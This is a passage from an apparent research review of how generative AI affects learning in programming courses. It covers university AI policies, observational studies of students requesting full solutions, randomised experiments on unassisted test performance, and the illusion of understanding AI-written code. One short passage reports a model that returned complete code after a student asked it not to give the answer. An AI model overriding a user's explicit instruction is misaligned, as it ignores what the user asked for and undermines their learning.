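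Counting copied lines is a poor way to judge copying in the maze program, because the decision that makes the search breadth-first takes up a single word, `popleft`. A student could copy twenty lines that display the maze and miss little of what the exercise teaches, or ask a model which route to extend next and miss the chance to work out the main idea. Line counts work quite well for essays and for programs taken from a friend.

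### The four policies on MIT's menu

With this much disagreement, each course needs to say where it draws the line. The MIT committee proposes that every course choose from four shared policies, for the whole course or for single assignments, and mark the choice with a traffic-light symbol.

Under the unrestricted policy, students may use any AI system for any purpose. The committee thinks this suits courses whose main assessment is done in class without AI, and assignments where judging and combining AI output is part of the work. A student could then submit a maze program pasted from an AI system without penalty, so the grade would have to depend mainly on other work.

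The support-only policy lets students use AI to brainstorm, debug, edit or get explanations, much as they might ask a classmate or a teaching assistant. They may not use it to produce all or a substantial part of a solution, and a course might also forbid pasting in the full assignment text. The committee expects this policy to be the right choice for many MIT courses, but says it needs the most thought because people disagree about what counts as support. Some think an AI-written outline goes too far. In the maze assignment, an outline would describe breadth-first search, which is the central step, so a teacher who adopts the policy would need to say whether students may ask for one.

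The third option requires students to use a particular AI tool in a particular way and hand in any records the teacher asks for. This makes sense when the aim is to learn programming with AI or to criticise its output. For example, students might get a model to write a maze program and then build a maze that exposes a mistake in the program.

The last policy the committee offers prohibits AI entirely. The committee warns that it is "essentially impossible" to police AI use as a study aid outside class, so a ban may leave real violations undetected and lead to false accusations. Under a ban, a student who asks AI what a queue is also breaks the same rule as one who submits a finished AI-written program.

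Whichever policy a teacher picks, the committee wants the syllabus to explain it in terms of what students should learn. In its meetings, students complained that guidance was confusing and varied between instructors. In the student newspaper's survey, however, 75% of undergraduates said that expectations on AI were clear. Instructors also had doubts, including about which cases to send to MIT's disciplinary committee. That committee's procedures are based on the assumption that submitted work is either the student's own or somebody else's, and a program that a student wrote and a model debugged fits neither description well.

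### How a request for help turns into a copied answer

A policy that allows support but forbids solutions works only if students can stop at support. Two studies in which researchers watched students work give reasons to doubt that they can.

Rahe and Maalej ran an experiment at the University of Hamburg in late 2023 with 37 volunteers from an introductory Java course. The students got an exercise and a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and ran on GPT-3.5, and the researchers recorded every message, paste and submission. Students first had to write code that crashed a small program with a hidden weakness, and then repair the program. The researchers chose this task because GPT-3.5 was bad at it; only about 9% of its solutions to the first part were correct.

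Fourteen students never used the chatbot. Of the 23 who did, nine began by asking for a full solution. The other 14 users began with a general question or a request for a hint, but eight of them later asked for the full solution, bringing the total to 17.

Few of these students seem to have set out to cheat. Nobody's first submission was the chatbot's code, and most students had submitted at least two unsuccessful attempts before they asked it to write any. Many then stopped working on their own programs. When students had used the chatbot between two submissions, 54% of the new submissions did the same thing as code it had written. The most common pattern was a loop in which a student pasted in the chatbot's code, got an error, asked for a fix and pasted again. Requests for an explanation made up only 7% of messages. Students who said they used AI regularly tended to ask for code more often,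 relative to other kinds of help.

The conditions probably made this worse. Students could not consult course notes, search the web or ask each other, so the chatbot was their only help, and nothing they did affected their grades. The loop also partly reflects the models of 2023, because current models would seldom get such an exercise wrong. Students would now avoid the frustration, but their first request for a solution would end the exercise.

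Hak and colleagues asked 14 undergraduates at the University of Southern California to talk aloud while writing three C++ programs, using any resources they liked. The tasks were to find the largest of several numbers, print a countdown with a one-second delay, and design a game. Eleven of the 14 asked a model for a full solution at least once, counting those who pasted in the whole task without comment. Most students tried the familiar first task themselves before asking for help, and nobody had a model write the code for it. Students asked for code early and often in the countdown task, which needed a technique they had not learned.

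Students did not always get the kind of help they asked for. One wrote "do not give me the answer but teach me how to do it", and the model returned complete code anyway. The same student asked for more game ideas, got a full game and used most of it. Another wanted help getting started, received a finished program and spent nine minutes working with it. A student can therefore end up with a solution instead of support without having chosen it. A tutor set up to withhold solutions could prevent this.

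Many of the students described AI as a last resort, but the recordings showed that most turned to it immediately after an error message. Nine of the 14 named saving time as their main motive, and one said, "I would absolutely prioritize my grade over my learning". When Payne and colleagues asked students at Georgia Tech why somebody might cheat, they most often mentioned gaps in the knowledge the course assumed (32%), ahead of poor time management (20%). A student who missed the lecture on queues would learn the most from working through the maze, but is also the least likely to make progress without a solution.

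These students did more than copy. Eight of them spent an average of nearly four minutes reading generated code, much longer than students typically spent pasting it. Hak and colleagues call the pattern pseudo-apprenticeship, because the students watched an expert solve the problem but never moved on to solving problems with less and less help. The study did not test learning, so we can't tell from it whether that reading makes up for the missing practice. It was also small, and the researchers deliberately recruited students who already used AI on their assignments.

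### Teaching students to ask for less

If part of the problem is how students phrase their requests, a course could teach them to phrase them better. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (*Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, 2026) tested this in an introductory course at the University of Toronto Mississauga in autumn 2025. They randomly assigned all 1,024 enrolled students to one of four kinds of instruction and analyzed the 431 who agreed to take part and completed every stage.

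The lesson covered how to write a request that makes a model act as a tutor. According to the researchers, a good request has six parts: the role the model should play, the student's level, the context, the specific difficulty, what the model must not give away, and how it should teach. For the maze, a student might tell the model she is a first-year student, ask it to act as her tutor, show it her program, and say that she does not understand why the order of routes in the queue matters. She would also tell it not to write any code and to ask her one question at a time.

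One group spent about a minute reading a two-sentence reminder to use AI as a tutor, not a shortcut. Another spent about three minutes reading three comic-strip scenarios with model requests. A third group spent 11 minutes on the same scenarios, choosing the best version of each part from three options. The last group chose the parts and also wrote them in their own words, with automatic feedback, which took 37 minutes.

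Before the lesson, students wrote requests that earned an average of 24% of the available points. They repeated the test right after the lesson and again about six weeks later, on paper and without AI, as a bonus question on the final exam.

| Instruction | Median time | Gain right after the lesson (percentage points) | Gain six weeks later (percentage points) | Final exam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
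| Two-sentence reminder | 0.9 minutes | 8 | 6 | 67.2% |
| Reading examples | 3.1 minutes | 39 | 15 | 70.8% |
| Choosing the parts | 11.1 minutes | 45 | 17 | 69.1% |
| Choosing and writing the parts | 36.9 minutes | 51 | 24 | 71.0% |

More demanding lessons produced larger gains, and some of the gain lasted, but even the best group had fallen back to 47% of the points by the end of the term. That last test had only one question, on a database topic from outside the course, so it may have understated what students remembered. Because every group received some instruction, the small gain from the reminder could have come from a term's experience with AI or from having taken the test before. The differences between groups do not have this problem, because students were assigned to groups at random.

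Before the lesson, students usually described their problem and its context but almost never told the model what to hold back. That instruction is the most likely to stop a request for help from producing a finished program, but students' gains in using it were among those that faded most. Even when a student remembers to include it, the model may not comply, as the Californian student found.

Final exam scores did not differ reliably between the groups. The trial could rule out differences of more than about eight points, but not smaller ones. Students' tutoring requests were scored on the same six-part scheme the lesson taught, so a high score shows that a student learned the scheme. Xiao and colleagues note that they tested whether students could write a tutoring request when asked, not whether they did so in their coursework. Students reported making such requests more than once a week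 on average, but the group that had seen only the reminder reported making them as often as the group with the longest lesson. *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* offers some evidence on actual behaviour. Pupils asked the chatbot for solutions less often after a mid-course lesson on asking for help instead, but the study found no other statistically significant benefit.

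## What do students learn when AI writes the code?

Teachers care about what students ask a model for because they expect students to learn less from receiving a finished program than from writing one. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by letting some learners practise with AI and then giving everyone a test without it. In some experiments the AI users did worse than the other learners, and in others they did as well or slightly better.

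### Why writing a program should teach more than receiving one

A student who writes and debugs the maze program herself has to recall the same few ideas about queues many times in an hour. Two findings from memory research suggest that this helps her learn them. People remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it (the generation effect). Recalling something also strengthens the memory more than studying it again does.

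A student who pastes the assignment into an AI model gets the same program without recalling anything. This is offloading, or letting a tool do the thinking the exercise was meant to require. According to cognitive load theory, people can hold only a few things in mind at once. In a maze-search exercise, a model that writes the drawing code may therefore even help, by leaving the student more attention for the search. If the model writes the search too, she has no reason to think about queues.

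Offloading may also affect how long students keep trying. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* cites three experiments in which AI help improved people's results in maths and reading but left them less persistent and less successful on later tasks without it.

AI could also help students learn more. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) divides learning into the number of topics a student gets through and how well she understands each one. A beginner who spends an hour looking for a missing bracket learns little about search algorithms, and a model could help her fix the error or explain the part of the lecture she missed. Using AI would then reduce her overall learning only if the harm to her understanding outweighed the benefit of covering more topics.

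Marks on the practice tasks can't show which of these happens, because AI raises them in both cases. Only an unassisted test can.

### What students remembered two days later

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, ran such a test at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. They gave 59 computing students, most of them in or just past their first programming course, half an hour for three short exercises in C, each a program with one unfinished function. About half could use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.5, and the others could use Google with its AI answers switched off. Both groups could copy the instructions into the tool. The analysis covers 55 students, leaving out three who never started the last exercise and one in the ChatGPT group who never used ChatGPT.

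| | ChatGPT (29 students) | Web search (26 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the three exercises | 89% | 69% |
| Recall quiz, straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall quiz, 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |
| Could accurately quote a line of their own code, straight afterwards | 48% | 85% |
| Could accurately quote a line, 48 hours later | 45% | 65% |
| Share of the code they considered their own | 45% | 81% |
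| Average time on the exercises | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |

The ChatGPT group did better on the exercises but worse on both quizzes. The gap in recall was about 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores were. The gap was already there by the end of the session and did not grow measurably over the next two days. Both groups forgot very little in that time, perhaps because taking the quiz once was good practice for taking it again.

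Students answered ten open quiz questions without seeing their code. Some were about general programming concepts, and others were about details of these particular exercises, such as how the student's solution dealt with unusual inputs. One asked for a line of the submitted program. Three markers scored each answer without knowing which group it came from. The quiz carefully measured what students remembered about the work, but it didn't require them to write a new program. A student could forget every line of her maze solution and still write another, as professional programmers often do. The question about the submitted line is the clearest test of memory, since a student who never typed the line has little chance of remembering it.

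Bergh and Vassar suggest offloading as the explanation, and the students' ratings of their own effort support it. Both groups found the exercises increasingly difficult, but reported effort rose much more in the web search group. The ChatGPT group also spent less time on the work, and three of its members finished the last exercise in under a minute. The experiment can't separate the effect of thinking less from the effect of spending less time with the code.

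The averages also combine two different ways of using ChatGPT. Fifteen of the 29 students pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the answer. The other 14 wrote their own code and asked ChatGPT only to check or debug it. Students chose how to use the tool, so even a large difference in recall between the two groups would not have shown that pasting caused it. One student tried to use ChatGPT as a tutor, asking it for questions and hints instead of solutions. The conversation kept returning to the same points, and the student ran out of time on the second exercise.

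### Experienced programmers learning something new

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) used a test closer to what programming courses are meant to teach. The study comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Its 52 participants were not students. Most were professional or freelance programmers, and 29 had been coding for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once.

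Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run, and to fetch a set of records and handle any that were missing. All of them could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write complete, correct solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, in which they had to explain concepts, read code and find mistakes in it. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of the quiz because they did not want to penalise small slips that a web search would fix.

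The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15% of the total (the paper gives 17%), or 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group was slightly faster on average, but the difference could easily be chance, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. AI did help people finish, since four of the 26 participants without it failed to complete the second task.

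The groups differed most on the questions about finding mistakes. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding how Trio runs functions, so fixing them meant learning one of the ideas in the quiz. This fits the view that people learn much of their programming by struggling to repair programs.

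Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
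| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The scores differ widely, but only two to seven people used each approach, and they chose it themselves. Somebody who spends half an hour asking for repairs was probably struggling from the start, and a curious programmer may both ask more about concepts and do better on quizzes. The table can suggest which habits to test in an experiment, but it can't show that adopting them helps students learn more. People who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it, so a rule against pasting may do little if students copy by hand instead, though this comparison wasn't randomised either.

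In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment service and checked screen recordings. Without such monitoring, a study's no-AI group may include people who used AI, which would hide part of any effect.

### Experiments that found no loss

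In the best-known early trial, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues, 2023), 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned Python over ten sessions. Some were given OpenAI's Codex, the model behind the first version of GitHub Copilot. Pupils with Codex got further in the code-writing tasks and made fewer mistakes. On an immediate test without AI, the two groups scored almost the same, 61.3% with Codex and 62.9% without. A week later the Codex group was slightly ahead, but the difference could have been chance.

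The trial is now mostly of historical interest because Codex is long out of date, but one part of its design still matters. After writing code with Codex, the pupils had to modify code by hand, and the two groups did equally well at this. All of them therefore got regular practice working on code themselves, which a student who just pastes and uploads a model's maze program does not get.

Lehmann and colleagues ran two laboratory experiments with students at a German university, most of whom had never used Python. Participants spent 45 minutes on a course of 24 short parts, each with an explanation, an example and an exercise. A randomly chosen group had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) beside the exercises. Everyone took a 20-question coding test without AI before and after the course, and earned one euro for each correct answer in the final test.

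In the first experiment, with 107 students, the laboratory's computers accidentally blocked copying and pasting. The researchers ran the experiment again three weeks later with 69 new students and pasting enabled.

| | Pasting blocked: ChatGPT | Pasting blocked: no AI | Pasting enabled: ChatGPT | Pasting enabled: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before the course (of 20) | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
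| Exercises solved during the course (of 24) | 16.3 | 15.1 | 18.0 | 14.3 |
| Correct after the course (of 20) | 9.0 | 7.9 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| Gain | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.2 |

ChatGPT users gained slightly more in both experiments, but chance could explain both differences. The experiments were too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. After adjusting for students' backgrounds, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about one question to a gain of two or three.

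Being able to paste changed what students asked for. With pasting blocked, they sent ChatGPT an average of 4.5 messages, 42% of which asked for a solution. With pasting enabled, they sent 7.7, and 64% asked for a solution. In the second experiment, students sent 42% of those requests without having tried the exercise. The number of requests for explanations stayed about the same.

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that pasting let students cover more topics but understand each one less, and that the two effects cancelled out. They found that ChatGPT users who could paste solved 1.7 more exercises than those who couldn't, but answered 1.4 fewer test questions than would be expected from the number of exercises they had solved. However, an exercise that ChatGPT solved counts towards a student's progress but teaches her less than one she solved herself, so her test score will look low for her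 progress even if she learned as much as she would have without pasting. Comparing test scores directly avoids this problem and shows no effect of pasting.

The students also rated their own progress. ChatGPT users rated theirs about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale than others who had improved by the same amount, so they overrated what they had learned. In Shen and Tamkin's study, by contrast, the AI group reported learning less. Experienced programmers may be better than beginners at noticing gaps in their knowledge.

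### The average over many trials

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, collected 14 randomised trials in which students learned with or without AI and then took an unassisted test. On average, AI access raised test scores by 0.19 standard deviations (uncertainty range 0.08 to 0.29), enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

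This is good evidence against the idea that any use of AI harms learning, but much weaker evidence about the effects of having AI write code. Only three of the trials were about programming. The rest covered subjects such as medicine, maths and English, and several tested tools that teachers or researchers had set up for tutoring. Contractor and Reyes left out studies of working professionals, so Shen and Tamkin's result is not in the average, and neither is the one from New South Wales.

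Contractor and Reyes's figures for programming also need adjusting. They report gains of 0.25 and 0.42 SD for the German experiments, but these are raw differences in final test scores, and the ChatGPT groups had already scored higher on the test before the course. After Lehmann and colleagues adjust for this and other differences in background, the gains shrink to roughly 0.1 and 0.2 SD. The other two programming trials are the one with Codex and one at the Technical University of Munich, which found almost no difference in learning.

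*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser et al., 2026) looked only at programming. Its ten studies of learning had 1,069 participants in total, from middle school to university. The average effect was a gain of 0.14 SD, but the range of uncertainty runs from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47, so it is unclear whether AI helped or harmed learning. In three of the ten studies, the AI group could still use AI in the final test, which therefore measured what students could do with help. The results of those three differed significantly from the results of the other seven. Six of the ten studies did not assign students to groups at random.

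Contractor and Reyes also ran their own experiment, with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on a test straight afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later, although the later result is less certain. These averages mostly reflect tutoring, because most of the students who used AI had it explain things, and only 9% relied on it mainly to write the essay. The few who delegated the writing handed in much better essays than students without AI, but had lost that advantage when they wrote another essay unaided a week later.

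### Homework outside the laboratory

Experiments last an hour or a few weeks, but a student may hand her homework to AI for years. To study longer periods, researchers have to use records of what students did, which makes it much harder to establish cause and effect.

*Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs* (Zhang, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) draws on an unusually good record of one assignment. A cloud computing course at Carnegie Mellon University, taken mostly by graduate students, set the same task from autumn 2020 to spring 2025. Students had to find the most influential users in Twitter data using PageRank, an algorithm that ranks people by how many others follow them and how influential those followers are. The course banned AI for this task. An autograder marked each submission immediately, and students could submit as often as they liked.

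Across the 721 sets of submissions, final programs became longer after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and the average amount of code that students changed between uploads almost tripled. Each upload also improved the score by less, though almost everyone still finished with full marks, as before. Zhang and colleagues think that many students were pasting in AI code, because models tend to rewrite parts of a program that nobody asked them to change. They had no direct record of AI use, but the assignment can't explain the trend because it stayed the same.

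The paper is less convincing on learning. Scores fell slightly on the individual projects and rose on the team project. Students who made larger edits tended to have lower project scores, but this was already true before ChatGPT, so it may only mean that weaker students rewrite more. The individual projects were also unsupervised homework with a typical score of about 94%, which left little room for scores to differ. None of the scores came from an unassisted test, so they can't show whether students knew less about PageRank in 2025 than in 2020.

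Lehmann and colleagues studied homework too, in two master's-level Python courses at a Dutch university in spring 2023. They estimated how likely each of the 113 students was to have used ChatGPT on a question by comparing the student's answer with 50 written by ChatGPT. Similar code is weak evidence of AI use, so they also used ChatGPT outages, which made it harder for some students to get help on some questions. Students whose earlier answers looked more like ChatGPT's did worse on later questions. Each earlier answer identical to ChatGPT's, rather than completely different, lowered marks on later questions by an estimated six points out of 100. That estimate is hard to believe, because ten such answers would lower marks by 60 points in courses where the average mark for a question was 95.

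The largest study of learning covers school subjects from maths to politics, but not programming. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 pupils aged roughly 12 to 18 in one Chinese county. Pupils reported when they had first used generative AI, after their teachers told them to check the registration dates in their apps. The local education authority supplied homework scores, homework completion times and results from monthly closed-book exams.

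The researchers measured how pupils' scores changed from the month before they began using AI, and compared this with the change over the same months among pupils who never used it. After six months, AI users scored 18% higher on homework and finished each assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64, but their exam scores had fallen by 20%. Scores on the entrance exams for senior high school and college fell by about as much, but the full drop took around two years to appear. If that is right, short experiments will miss much of the harm.

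The losses were concentrated among the four fifths of AI users who finished their homework unusually fast and still got high marks, as pupils would if they were copying answers. AI users who took as long as everyone else had higher homework scores and similar exam results.

The method assumes that without AI both groups would have changed in the same way. If a pupil who was losing interest in school started to use AI for homework just as his exam results began to fall, the method would count the whole decline as an effect of AI. The estimated loss is 1.4 SD in monthly exams, many times larger than the effects in most trials. It is so large partly because an average over seven to nine subjects varies less between pupils than a single subject does. Measured against the spread in a single subject, the loss is about half as large, which is still very large. The direction is easier to believe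 than the size, because it agrees with a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted use of GPT-4 lowered high school pupils' later maths scores.

### What explains the disagreement

The experiments whose designs are easiest to compare differ in more than their results.

| Experiment | Learners | Time to learn | Payment for the later test score | Unassisted test | AI group's result |
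|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergh and Vassar | Computing students near the start of their degree | Up to 30 minutes; could stop when finished | No | Recall of the exercises and their own code | Lower |
| Shen and Tamkin | Mostly experienced programmers | Up to 35 minutes; told to work as fast as possible | No | Concepts, reading code, finding mistakes | Lower |
| Lehmann and colleagues | Students, mostly new to Python | 45 minutes for everyone | Yes | Short coding exercises | No reliable difference |
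| Contractor and Reyes | Undergraduates writing an essay | Up to 35 minutes; most used all of it | Yes | Questions about the topic; a new essay | Higher |

In the two experiments that found a loss, participants had no incentive to learn beyond finishing the tasks. In the other two, participants earned more if they did well on the test and gained nothing by finishing early. Students who had a reason to learn and time to fill may have used AI in ways that did them little harm. The four experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this, but the Chinese pupils who kept spending as much time on homework fit the same pattern. An ordinary take-home assignment is closer to the experiments that found a loss, because the marks depend on the program and the student can stop as soon as it passes.

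Shen and Tamkin's AI users learned less than the others despite spending nearly as long on the tasks, so time doesn't fully explain the difference. The AI users spent much of their time reading and writing messages, and had fewer errors to solve themselves.

The results also depend on the test. AI users did worse at remembering their own code and finding mistakes, which people learn largely by working through a program. They did about as well as other students when asked to write short programs like the ones they had practised. The same student might write a simple loop as well as her classmates but be slower to see why it fails. A course that wants graduates who can check AI-written code should worry more about their ability to find mistakes.

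Prior knowledge probably matters too, though the evidence conflicts. In the German experiments, the benefit of ChatGPT was about two and a half questions out of 20 larger for students who had scored above the middle on the first test. Kazemitabaar and colleagues also found signs that pupils with more programming experience gained more from Codex. But among the Chinese pupils, high achievers lost the most, perhaps because they had been learning more from their homework.

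All the experiments in the table used chat assistants, with models up to GPT-4.5. A student using a chat assistant has to describe the problem, read the reply and put the code in the right place. Some of Shen and Tamkin's participants reread the task several times to decide what to ask. With a coding agent, which reads the files itself, the student does almost none of this. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, which is plausible, but they did not test any.

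## Why do students believe they understand code they could not write?

A model that writes the maze program will usually explain it too. A typical explanation is that the program searches outward from the start, keeps its unfinished routes in a queue and marks the squares it has visited, so the first route it finds to the exit is the shortest. A first-year student can follow this correct explanation in a few seconds, and may then feel that she understands the program. If she would do worse on a test than she expects, she has a false sense of understanding.

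### What the explanation leaves out

A teacher could ask her what would happen if the queue became a stack. As the small maze showed, the program would still find a way out, but not always the shortest one. The explanation mentions the queue but doesn't make clear that the guarantee of a shortest route depends on the order in which routes leave the queue.

Suppose next that steps have different costs. The exit is two ordinary steps from the start, and each costs 1 coin, so walking there costs 2 coins. A tunnel leads straight from the start to the exit and costs 10 coins. If the teacher adds the tunnel to the list of possible moves, the program chooses it, because the program minimizes the number of steps, not the total cost.

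Finding the lowest-cost route takes another method, Dijkstra's algorithm, which always extends the route with the lowest total cost so far. From the starting point, it queues two routes, the tunnel at a cost of 10 and the first ordinary step at a cost of 1. It extends the ordinary step, reaches the exit at a total cost of 2, and returns that route before it extends the tunnel route.

A student who knows this might switch to a queue that releases the cheapest route first and leave the rest of the program alone. She would still get the tunnel, because the program marks a square as visited as soon as any route reaches it. The tunnel route would mark the exit, and the program would ignore the cheaper route that got there later. To fix this, she would have to wait to mark a square until a route to it leaves the queue. Early marking does no harm in breadth-first search, because no later route to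 a square can be shorter. She could not learn from the explanation that the timing matters.

### Four ways of knowing a program

These questions ask for different kinds of knowledge.

| What the student can do | A question about the maze program | Does the explanation answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Say what the code is for | What does the program return, and why does it keep a record of visited squares? | Yes |
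| Trace it | How many squares has it marked when it returns the route through the small maze? | No. The answer is nine of the twelve open squares |
| Change it | How would you make it find the cheapest route? | No |
| Write it | Starting from an empty file, find the route with the fewest stops between two stations on a railway map | No. She has to see that this is the same problem |

The tasks usually get harder from top to bottom, but a student can manage one lower down and fail one above it. Some of the Finnish students whose programs passed every test could not describe what their own loops did.

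Knowing what code is for is often enough. Professional programmers use libraries every day without reading the code inside them. Students run into trouble when they know only what a piece of code is for but believe they also understand how it works and could write it themselves. Psychologists have found that people make similar mistakes about far simpler things.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

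*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of how well people think they understand everyday objects. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower ratings than at first.

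People often think they understand how something works better than they do, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. In their studies, people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Someone trying to recall a capital city either comes up with a name or doesn't, but a vague idea of how a zipper works can feel complete until they have to describe how the teeth lock.

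*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts produce the result. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, a student who asks herself whether she understands the maze program may instead be answering the easier question of whether she knows what it is for.

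Text that reads smoothly feels familiar, and readers can easily mistake that feeling for knowledge, especially while the answer is still on the screen. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* reports that learners are particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. Many then assume that because they can follow an account of what happens, they also know why it happens.

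Students may get little practice at writing their own explanations. In *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants*, which covers 31 studies, Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen (2025) note that students prefer AI explanations of code to their own, although some AI explanations contain mistakes. The preference is reasonable if the aim is to read a good explanation, but in Rozenblit and Keil's procedure, trying to write one led people to lower their ratings of their own understanding.

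*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that the illusion will grow as access gets easier. The paper is an essay, and it does not measure this growth. The experiments on zippers also can't show how often the same illusion occurs with code. To show that, a study has to measure both what students can do with a program and what they think they can do.

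### Reading code that a model wrote

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, measured the first of these. Their 32 participants, students at Northeastern University in Boston, had finished one introductory Python course and no other computing course. In each of five tasks, they read a short description of a function and worked out what it should return for three inputs. They then read an AI-written function for the same problem and predicted what it would actually return for those inputs. Half of the functions contained a mistake, and the researchers reminded students that the code might be wrong.

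In one problem, a function must reverse each word in a list and then sort the list. Given "cat" and "dog", it should return "god" and "tac". A faulty version reverses the words again after sorting, so it returns "dog" and "cat". A student can work out the correct output from the description alone, but to predict the faulty version's output she has to follow the code line by line.

Students gave three correct answers about the description in 59% of the tasks, but three correct predictions about the code in only 32.5%. Even when they understood the description perfectly, they failed on the code more than half the time, and they did significantly worse when the code was faulty.

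Of the 32 students, 29 predicted at least once that the code would return what the description called for when it actually returned something else. Only three said afterwards that they had assumed the code would do as described. Zi and colleagues see these errors as automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine's output. But some students may have been stuck and repeated their earlier answer because they had no better one, which would suggest a lack of understanding but not a false belief.

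Students often got stuck. More than half met Python features they didn't know, such as `word[::-1]`, which reverses a word. Others did not recognise built-in functions or, in a few cases, basic ideas such as a function that calls itself. The code came from Code Llama, a model that was already dated when the study appeared. A current model would rarely get such easy problems wrong, but it would still write compact code in a style that beginners haven't learned to read.

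More experienced programmers also have trouble recognizing when an AI is wrong. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers assertions written by an AI. An assertion is a line stating something that should be true at that point in the program, for example that every square on the route is open. Participants judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones only 49% of the time, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

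### Finishing a task without understanding the code

Students who can't follow AI-written code might still learn it by working with it. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) tested this with 15 graduate students in computer science. The students first had half an hour, without AI, to add a feature to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines. They then added a similar feature with GitHub Copilot. After each round they answered eight questions about the application, such as which file to change for a new error message or what deleting a certain block of code would do.

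With Copilot, the students passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 automated tests, up from 4.2 without it, and finished the first part of the task in half the time. Their scores on the questions were 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot but scored 5 out of 15 on the questions.

Everybody worked without Copilot first, so by the second round they had already spent half an hour in the application. That should have raised their second score, which makes the lack of improvement more striking. But fifteen people are too few to rule out a moderate gain or loss.

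On average, the students who understood the application better went back about 11 times to look at the code after writing some of it, compared with twice for the others. The students with lower scores spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's replies, compared with 8% for the rest. Perhaps reading replies teaches people less than inspecting code, as the zipper experiments would suggest, but weaker students may also have needed more replies.

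The previous section's experiments all used chat assistants, but *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent. The study randomly assigned 54 computing students at two American colleges to build a variant of tic-tac-toe with either an agent that edited their files directly or a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines. The chatbot's users therefore had to put the program together themselves. None of the students knew that a test would follow.

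Agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on 12 questions about their own code. They were worse at recognising parts of their program and even at saying what a given piece was for. The only questions on which they did not clearly fall behind asked what would happen if a piece of code changed.

Finally, both groups had 20 minutes to add a reset button, coloured symbols and a new way to win, with only the chatbot to help. The agent group, which started with programs that worked better, did slightly better. Among students whose first programs were equally good, the agent users did worse. Balepur and colleagues conclude that agents give students better code to start from but leave them less able to use it. Comparing students this way probably exaggerates the loss, because a student who matched an agent's program by writing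 it herself was likely a stronger programmer to begin with.

### Feeling helped, then struggling

Neither of those experiments shows a widespread false sense of understanding, because many participants knew what they had missed. Ten of the 15 Copilot users said it had not helped them understand the application. Agent users reported weaker understanding than chatbot users did, and one said, "I didn't have to think at all", but they still preferred the agent.

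*Between Tool and Trouble* (Rojas-Galeano, Tejada and Marmolejo-Ramos, 2025) reports on a two-part exam taken by 20 students in an introductory Java course in Bogotá. In the first part, the students had 90 minutes to build a program for managing a cinema's listings, using any AI they liked. A week later, they had 30 minutes to make a small addition to their own program on an offline computer.

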